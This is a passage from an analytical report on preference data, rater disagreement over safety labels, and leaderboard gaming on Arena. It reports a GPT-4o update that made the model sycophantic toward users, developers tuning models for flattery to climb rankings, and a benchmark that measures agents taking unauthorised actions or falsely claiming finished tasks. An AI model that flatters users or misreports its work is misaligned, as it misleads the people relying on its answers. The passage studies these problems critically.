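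The evidence that models' answers are alike is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the survey. Researchers usually collect comparisons by generating each answer independently. A set of four such answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

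To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge choose whichever answer better fitted a given value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers barely moved towards that value, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the untrained version about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge picked the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the change.

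The researchers then built Community Alignment with this method. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to distinguish an annotator's stable preferences from chance.

Forcing answers to differ has a drawback, however. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of its annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. This was probably because sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. For example, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. A reward model trained on these votes might penalise the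 subject even when it is relevant.

### Split votes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what raters disagree about, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref had four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 had three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

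The researchers read small samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
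| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. The list makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Answers also differ in length when raters agree, so a difference in length may not have caused the split. Some raters might also have chosen differently on another day.

A reward model should predict a smaller gap in score between two answers when people disagree about which is better. The researchers trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured this gap. It averaged 1.57 when raters agreed, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when different raters strongly preferred different answers, which is closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

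Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, but that is only part of the cause. If two raters choose A and two choose B, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all four votes should predict a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. To do this for new answers, it has to predict from the text which pairs will divide people. Even when Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote, the gap between the two answers' scores identified split pairs no better than guessing.

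A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, was better at detecting when raters disagreed. Given one pair of answers from MultiPref that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, it would identify the disputed pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted individual votes as accurately as the standard model, at about 66%. AI judges had the same problem as standard reward models. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

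### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Training on human choices can also change the opinions a chatbot expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from US opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. It concluded that the answers of models tuned with human feedback had shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

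OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and very conservative people less closely than the untuned davinci did, but the drop was larger for very conservative people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a group's spread of answers, davinci scored 0.77 for both groups, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. One reason for the lower scores is that the tuned model often put nearly all its probability on a single answer, such as more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, a level of agreement no large group would match.

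The study can't show whether this came from the raters, the company's instructions to them or other parts of the training. The raters' backgrounds don't obviously explain it, since few of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with how people had answered. On the US polls, the reward models came closest to people from the South and those with less formal education, almost the reverse of the earlier result for chatbots. The order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

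The conversion may explain some of this. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, so it will match whichever group spreads its answers most evenly, whatever that group believes. If people with less education gave more varied answers, they would appear better represented. Reward models also start as language models trained on large amounts of text, so their opinions may come from that text rather than from raters' votes. Elle tried to steer the reward models towards a group's views by describing the group in the prompt, but this was not enough to correct their biases.

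## Disagreement between groups over safety and offence

A safety label judges a single answer, unlike a vote on quality, which compares two. Suppose a chatbot's joke mocks a small religious group. Most raters may find it harmless, while nearly all members of that group call it harmful. A majority vote would then label the joke safe, and a developer who trains or tests a model on that label would not see the group's objection. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on average preferences, arguing that it hides legitimate differences between groups, but accepts that developers could combine judgements in ways that keep the disagreement.

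### Safety in ordinary conversations

Leaderboard votes are a poor way to find disagreements over safety and offence, because ordinary conversations seldom give raters anything unsafe to judge. HUMAINE's participants compared models both overall and on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of the safety comparisons were ties, compared with 10% of the overall comparisons. They suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that people can't judge safety from this kind of conversation.

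The topics make the second explanation plausible. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included sports, technology and cooking. If two models each supply a decent recipe, a rater has no reason to call one safer. Health, which could raise safety issues, was the most common subject but made up only 13% of the conversations.

So many ties also leave little data for comparing groups. In HUMAINE's smallest group, each model had about 132 comparisons, and at that tie rate only about 46 would produce a winner on safety. A win rate based on 46 results has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with targeted scenarios, such as sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice.

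### DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last one. The project has two parts:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in India and the US | 123, in the US |
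| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Raters per conversation | 60–70 | 104 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Recruitment balanced by | Country and gender | Ethnicity, age and gender |

Most datasets of this kind have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups of raters on a single conversation. In DICES-350, all 104 remaining raters judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to their having seen different conversations.

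The questions covered harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. By this rule, about 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. But the rule is sensitive to mistakes. A rater with a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

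The crowd was more lenient than the company's safety experts. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases (30% of all conversations) the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The crowd may have missed some problems, but these experts also write the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have applied a stricter standard.

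*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) looked for group differences in about 101,000 of these ratings by 252 people. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White men or women to give a rating other than safe. East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of calling a conversation unsafe. If a White man had a 12% chance of doing so, an East Asian woman would have about a 6% chance.

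These estimates rest on few people, since the East Asian group had only 24 raters, men and women combined. Adding combinations also barely improved the statistical model's predictive score, from −47,374 to −47,349. The paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other on whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

In the opening example of Homan and colleagues' paper, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The history of lynching in the US makes a real difference between the groups likely here, although chance alone would produce a gap that large in about seven of 350 conversations, and the paper chose this one as an illustration.

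The majority label for this conversation depends on the mix of raters. In DICES-350, where White raters were about a quarter of the pool, 59% of all raters called the conversation unsafe. If White raters made up 60% of the pool, close to their share of US adults, and each group judged as before, the share calling it unsafe would fall to 48%.

### Majority votes, averages and group thresholds

Suppose 100 raters judge two answers, and 30 of them call each answer unsafe. Eighty raters belong to group X and 20 to group Y. The first answer offends mainly group Y, while the second is doubtful for everyone:

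| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group X: raters who say unsafe | 15 of 80 (19%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Group Y: raters who say unsafe | 15 of 20 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Majority vote | Safe | Safe |
| Average score (0 = safe, 1 = unsafe) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unsafe if most of any group says so | Unsafe | Safe |

The average keeps more information than the majority vote, because a developer can choose a stricter cut-off. But a cut-off of 0.25 would flag both answers, and one of 0.35 would flag neither. Only the per-group threshold distinguishes them. If five raters were drawn at random from this population, a third of panels would include nobody from group Y, and no rule could recover the group's views from those panels' ratings.

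A per-group threshold needs many raters in each group to avoid false alarms. Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of calling an answer unsafe, whatever their group, and a developer checks eight groups:

| Raters in each group | Chance that at least one group has an "unsafe" majority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | Under 1% |

The rule also gives every group a veto. If most members of a conservative religious group call factual advice about contraception unsafe, the rule flags that advice too. Someone still has to decide which objections count, because more data won't settle that question.

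### Offence across world regions

In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues studied 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The comments were not chatbot answers, and the researchers deliberately chose many that earlier raters had disagreed about.

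To measure regional differences, Davani and colleagues used a ratio from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023):

ratio = agreement within a group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A ratio of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with members of their own group. To test for chance, an analyst compares the real ratio with those of random groups, created by shuffling the raters' demographic labels. Agreement below is on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

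| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and its neighbours) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

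The top three ratios remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the next three are significant only without it. A careful group can score above 1 without having distinctive opinions, because careful people agree more with each other than with careless outsiders. But if carefulness were the only cause, the less careful regions should score below 1, and none did. Region therefore seems to matter, but only a little, because agreement within each region is so low that most of the disagreement must be between people from the same region. Saakyan and colleagues also found small demographic effects in safety ratings.

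Grouping people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values produced more varied results, with ratios from 0.75 to 1.46. Members of the group with the lowest ratio agreed with outsiders more than with each other, so similar answers about morality didn't guarantee similar judgements of offence.

The paper's examples of regional conflict are weaker evidence. One is a comment that blames feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. With only about three raters per region, such splits are common. If each region's label were a coin toss, 27% of comments would split the regions four against four.

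The same problem affects the finding that regions disagree most about comments mentioning religion, gender or sexual orientation. The standard deviation of the regional labels averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for randomly selected ones. If the labels are yes or no, as in the examples, assigning them by coin toss would give an average of about 0.46. Comments about social groups are clearly contentious, but the figure doesn't show that each region has a consistent standard of its own.

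### Training on one group's labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether group differences carry over into a model's behaviour. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five of an uncensored model's answers to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

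Men tended to rate answers as less toxic than women did, and their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If 50% of women rated an answer above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of men would. Country, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

The researchers then trained seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards higher-rated answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1:

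| Raters whose judgements trained the model | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters affected the models, but the effects were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

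The scores also don't show that some groups' ratings produce better models, because GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by one standard of emotional awareness. A model trained on Black raters' judgements may have learned a different standard, which those raters might prefer. To test this, each group would need to judge both the models trained on its own ratings and those trained on the other group's.

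Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement within the pool:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting and that the disagreement itself is useful information about safety. The improvement may also come from having more data. Each answer had about three raters, so using every rating gives about three times as many labels as a majority vote. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed discards about 85% of the answers.

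The average is a fairer comparison because it also gives one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. With three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the study broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. The experiment favours averaging over a crude majority rule, but it doesn't isolate the effect of including minority views.

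*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes the different aim of training a model so that the spread of its answers matches the spread of people's values. It notes that there are few published attempts at this. The approach seems better suited to questions of opinion than to safety, because a model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time is still doing harm, even if 30% of people accept that answer.

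### Careless raters and unclear questions

Some disagreement over safety may have little to do with values. A DICES-350 rater spent about two minutes on each conversation and nearly 12 hours in total, long enough for attention to slip. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that sincere beliefs are still hard to separate from mistakes and poor task design.

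Such filters can also remove the wrong people. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked each suspicious case by hand before excluding anyone, but a person from a small group with a distinctive view of harm would still be more likely to be flagged.

Raters may also interpret the question differently. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses DICES-990 to test whether AI models can simulate human judgements, gives the wording of the overall question, which asks whether a reply is unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and misinformation. In the example, the chatbot tells someone they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater might consider this manipulative and another merely awkward, so they could choose different labels even if they agree about what is harmful.

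In D3CODE, participants could say that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. This is the opposite of what we would expect from differences in English fluency. Some participants in regions with lower rates may have guessed instead of admitting confusion, which would add noise to those regions' ratings.

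Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance what disagreement between raters will mean. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own opinions, so disagreement may reflect real differences in belief. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply a written standard, so disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear.

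To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

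Carelessness probably explains no more than a quarter of the disagreement in the group giving opinions, unless the detailed guidelines given to another group also made people more attentive. Careless people should have been about equally common in all three groups, but those with detailed guidelines disagreed only 6% of the time, compared with 26% for those giving opinions. The rest of the disagreement could come from different values or from different ideas of what "hateful" means.

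High agreement doesn't make the labels right. The 20 people with detailed guidelines were applying someone else's standard, and if that standard left out a kind of abuse that one group often experiences, they could all have agreed on the wrong label. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that when the standard is written down, outsiders can at least see the belief behind the labels and challenge it.

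Whether raters should apply a set policy or give their own opinions depends on what the labels are for. A company enforcing a content policy needs raters to apply it consistently, while someone studying whom an answer offends needs their opinions. DICES mixes the two purposes, since its raters gave their own judgements but could mark a reply as unsafe for promoting a brand.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters who follow written guidelines record which one they applied to each item. Most projects do not keep this information. With it, a developer could check whether two raters who disagreed had applied different guidelines or had interpreted the same one differently.

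## What happens when developers tune models to one crowd

Developers can use a crowd's votes to change their models as well as to compare them. They can study the votes on a site such as Arena and train a model towards the crowd's choices, or test several unreleased versions and release the one the crowd prefers. The model then ranks higher when the same crowd votes again. This is ordinary product improvement if the crowd's taste matches that of the people who will use the model, but otherwise the model can climb the ranking without getting better for anyone outside the crowd.

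Arena tells visitors that AI companies test many variations of a model before release, and that feedback on codenamed models can influence which ones move forward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared on the site as "Nano-Banana" during testing. Arena says that by late April 2025 it had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 evaluations of public models.

### Picking the best of many private variants

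The best-known criticism of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and identified unreleased models by asking each one who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google, but none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

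A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if its models are no better than anyone else's. If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve, the best one will be above their average by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation) times a number that depends on how many there are. That number is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. This gives the following expected gains in Elo points:

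| Variants tested | Spread of 6 points | Spread of 15 points | Spread of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| 27 | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 13 | 34 | 67 |

Chance would produce a spread of roughly 6 points among identical models with 3,000 votes each. Larger spreads require real differences between the variants.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several variants of a model, but their paper reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in.

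Arena's estimate of 11 points is close to the table's 13 for identical models, so it seems to cover only luck. New votes reduce the part of a lead that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between variants. Suppose ten variants have a measured spread of 15 points, including the 6 points of noise. The winner's expected lead is 23 points, of which about 4 are luck and 19 will remain after any number of new votes from the same crowd.

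Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence if the winning variant is better for people in general. But some variants may differ mainly in how well they suit Arena's voters, and more votes from those voters would only confirm the choice. To find out whether the winner is better for people in general, someone would have to test it and the rejected variants with a different group of raters.

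Even the 11 points that Arena accepts would matter today, because that is the gap between third and tenth place on the late November text ranking.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with ordinary noise. Arena is right, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With confidence intervals this wide, keeping the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

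Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. This gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. It suggests that variants of one model can really differ on Arena, but one pair is too little evidence to choose a realistic spread of scores for the simulation.

### Prompts and votes as training data

Private tests also give developers data. In its policy, LMSYS (2024) promised developers the rating of each unreleased model and a sample of up to 20% of the votes on that model. A developer that runs its own model can also record every prompt that Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena's prompts that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

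The researchers estimated each developer's access from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, and together with Meta and Anthropic they had 62.8%. The shares are uneven partly because Arena shows new and top-voted models more often, which it says it does regardless of who made them. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

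Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models. In the paper's current version, these have 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, have another 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Prompts from one month help a developer prepare for the next, because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% arrived again word for word in January 2025.

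To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code. The researchers then compared the three versions with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

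| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is where the paper's widely quoted 112% gain comes from. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase is worth about 200 Elo points against this opponent. The knowledge score fell slightly.

Arena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a high correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters, since an AI judge may reward a familiar style more or less than people do.

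The experiment also doesn't establish that the gain is specific to Arena. The model with no Arena data had trained on more maths, code and multilingual tasks, so the others may have had more practice with ordinary English requests. MMLU is a poor test of this, since a model can become much more pleasant to talk to without learning new facts. A better test would be to have a different crowd, such as HUMAINE's participants, compare the three versions. If the version with the most Arena data won by as much there, Arena's data would be good general training material, but if its advantage disappeared, the model would have learned the taste of Arena's voters.

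### Was the policy secret or unfair?

Singh and colleagues called the testing of multiple private variants an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Both are partly right, because the 2024 policy allowed anonymous tests and sharing the results privately with developers, but didn't mention testing several variants at once. After the criticism, Arena added a sentence to its 2025 policy that allows this.

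Arena and its critics still disagree about whether access was equal in practice. Arena says any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more models. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a smaller lab can't use an option it doesn't know about. They say Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they learned of the practice only by asking Arena about something else. Neither side has published a record of which developers asked for tests and which Arena turned down.

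### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the version's battles so people could judge for themselves.

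LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site. By April 11 it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the technology news site TechCrunch. Tuning the experimental version for conversation had therefore made it much more popular with Arena's voters. Tone probably explains some of the difference, because the experimental version fell when Arena adjusted its scores for emojis and positive sentiment.

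The basic problem in this case was that the ranking described a model nobody could use. A company that chose Maverick for its score would have got a model that gave quite different answers. The case doesn't show that other people would have disliked the experimental version.

### The GPT-4o update

This loop can also occur without a leaderboard, because a popular chatbot has its own crowd of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

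OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on May 2, that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually. One of them added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

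OpenAI therefore described user ratings as one of several causes, and did not estimate how much each contributed. The company's checks before release had a similar weakness. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The users who tried it could not have caught the problem by voting for what they liked, because they liked the sycophantic answers.

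An earlier OpenAI post, from April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Leaderboard votes are also short-term feedback. A person who enjoys one flattering answer may find the same flattery tiresome or harmful after a month.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has revised its rules several times since these disputes. This table compares the policy of May 2024 with the version online in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

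| | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several private variants of a model | Not mentioned | Allowed, if the site has room |
| Results of private tests | Go only to the developer | Go only to the developer |
| Score of a model released after private testing | No special label | Preliminary until enough new votes arrive |
| Model listed before its general release | Not allowed | Allowed if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model |
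| Data for developers from private tests | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, with no stated limit |
| Retired models | No public list | Public list |

The written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem. The 2024 policy already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, but under the new one, Arena will also remove a model if the released version differs. Most of these rules were in place by April 2026, when Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers choose a system prompt for a public model. That permission, which would have given developers another way to adapt a model to the site, is no longer in the October version.

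In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised a preliminary label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously, but "enough" votes is vague, and the policy doesn't specify whether the old votes still count. If they do, new votes reduce the advantage from a lucky score but don't eliminate it. An 11-point advantage from 3,000 test votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and 3 points after 8,000.

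Arena has not adopted the paper's two main recommendations, which were to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number each developer can test, for example at three. Outsiders still can't tell whether a listed model was the only candidate or the best of 30, so they can't correct for the selection.

### Arena's customers

Arena's finances have changed more than its rules. In 2024 LMSYS said that the project was funded entirely by gifts with no conditions attached. In September 2025 Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. In *$100M in eight months*, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos announced that annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. That figure is a projection of recent sales over a full year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone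 uses*, notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. In the report, Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs.

Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. No evidence has emerged that payment improves a model's rank, and the ranking would soon lose its value if people suspected it was for sale. Payment is more likely to affect the feedback loop, because a lab that buys a detailed account of what Arena's users like can tune its models to them more precisely than a lab that sees only the public scores.

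In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This is faster than waiting for votes, but it ranks new models by past voters' preferences. If developers could query such a reward model freely, they could test thousands of variants instead of the dozens they test now, and some variants would score well because of the reward model's errors.

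Other new rankings rely less on taste. Also in July, Arena added one that takes factual accuracy into account. Its Alignment Index, launched in October, measures whether AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Developers can't improve a model's results on these measures just by making it more likeable, but they could still tune it to them.

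### Why a ranking can't show shared drift

If every developer tunes its models to the same crowd, the leaderboard may not change. Suppose ten developers each make their model more flattering, and this raises each model's score with voters by 20 Elo points relative to an unflattering model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, and the differences among these ten stay the same, so their order does too. Prolific warns that models could all become more agreeable together without any movement on the leaderboard.

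A developer that refuses to tune its models to the voters still loses ground in the ranking. In HUMAINE's votes, a one-standard-deviation advantage in sycophancy was worth about 20 points after Prolific controlled for the models' strength. Losing 20 points would drop the leader of Arena's late November ranking to a tie for fourth place.

Old models that never change could serve as a baseline. If new models kept gaining on them, the answers would have changed in some way, but votes alone would not show whether they had become more useful or more flattering. Arena also retires most old models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing, or almost never showed, 205 of 243 public models, and only 47 of the 243 were officially listed as retired at the time.

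A retired model's score also depends on who was voting while it was active. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left early was never judged by most of the Russian-speaking voters. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, changing the mix of tasks and retiring one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. The researchers chose win rates that made such a reversal possible, so the simulation shows how the problem can arise but not how often it does.

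Detecting a drift that models share requires measuring the behaviour itself. Prolific did this with its AI-judged sycophancy scores and found that newer models were not more sycophantic. Across the 51 models in its data through June 2026, the correlation between sycophancy and the order in which models joined the leaderboard was about 0.01. One developer's flagship, which Prolific doesn't name, went from among the most sycophantic to roughly neutral in a single generation.

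This is good evidence against a strong trend, but with 51 models the margin of error is almost 0.3 either way, so a modest rise or fall is still possible. The AI judge could also miss flattery that has become subtler.

Prolific found that the share of comparisons in which a less effective answer won on surface qualities, such as flattery or length, rose from 6.6% to nearly 9%. It attributes the rise to competition rather than to worse models, because small differences in style decide more votes as models become equally useful. A developer near the top of such a ranking may therefore be more tempted to tune for style, which may be an easier way to gain a few points than improving the answers.

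Prolific keeps HUMAINE's conversations private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the sycophancy scores. Arena shares conversations with developers whose models it tests, which helps them improve their models and makes its ranking easier to tune for. Deliberate vote manipulation can also distort the rankings on any open voting site, even when no developer has tuned a model to the crowd.

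## Ways of combining votes from people who disagree

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to draft letters to patients after surgery. Nurses will type the requests, patients will read the letters, surgeons can tell whether the instructions are right, and taxpayers fund the service. These groups could easily prefer different models, and collecting more votes wouldn't settle which group should decide. People who run leaderboards have a similar choice among current users, the general public, people affected by the models, and experts.

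### Whose ranking it should be

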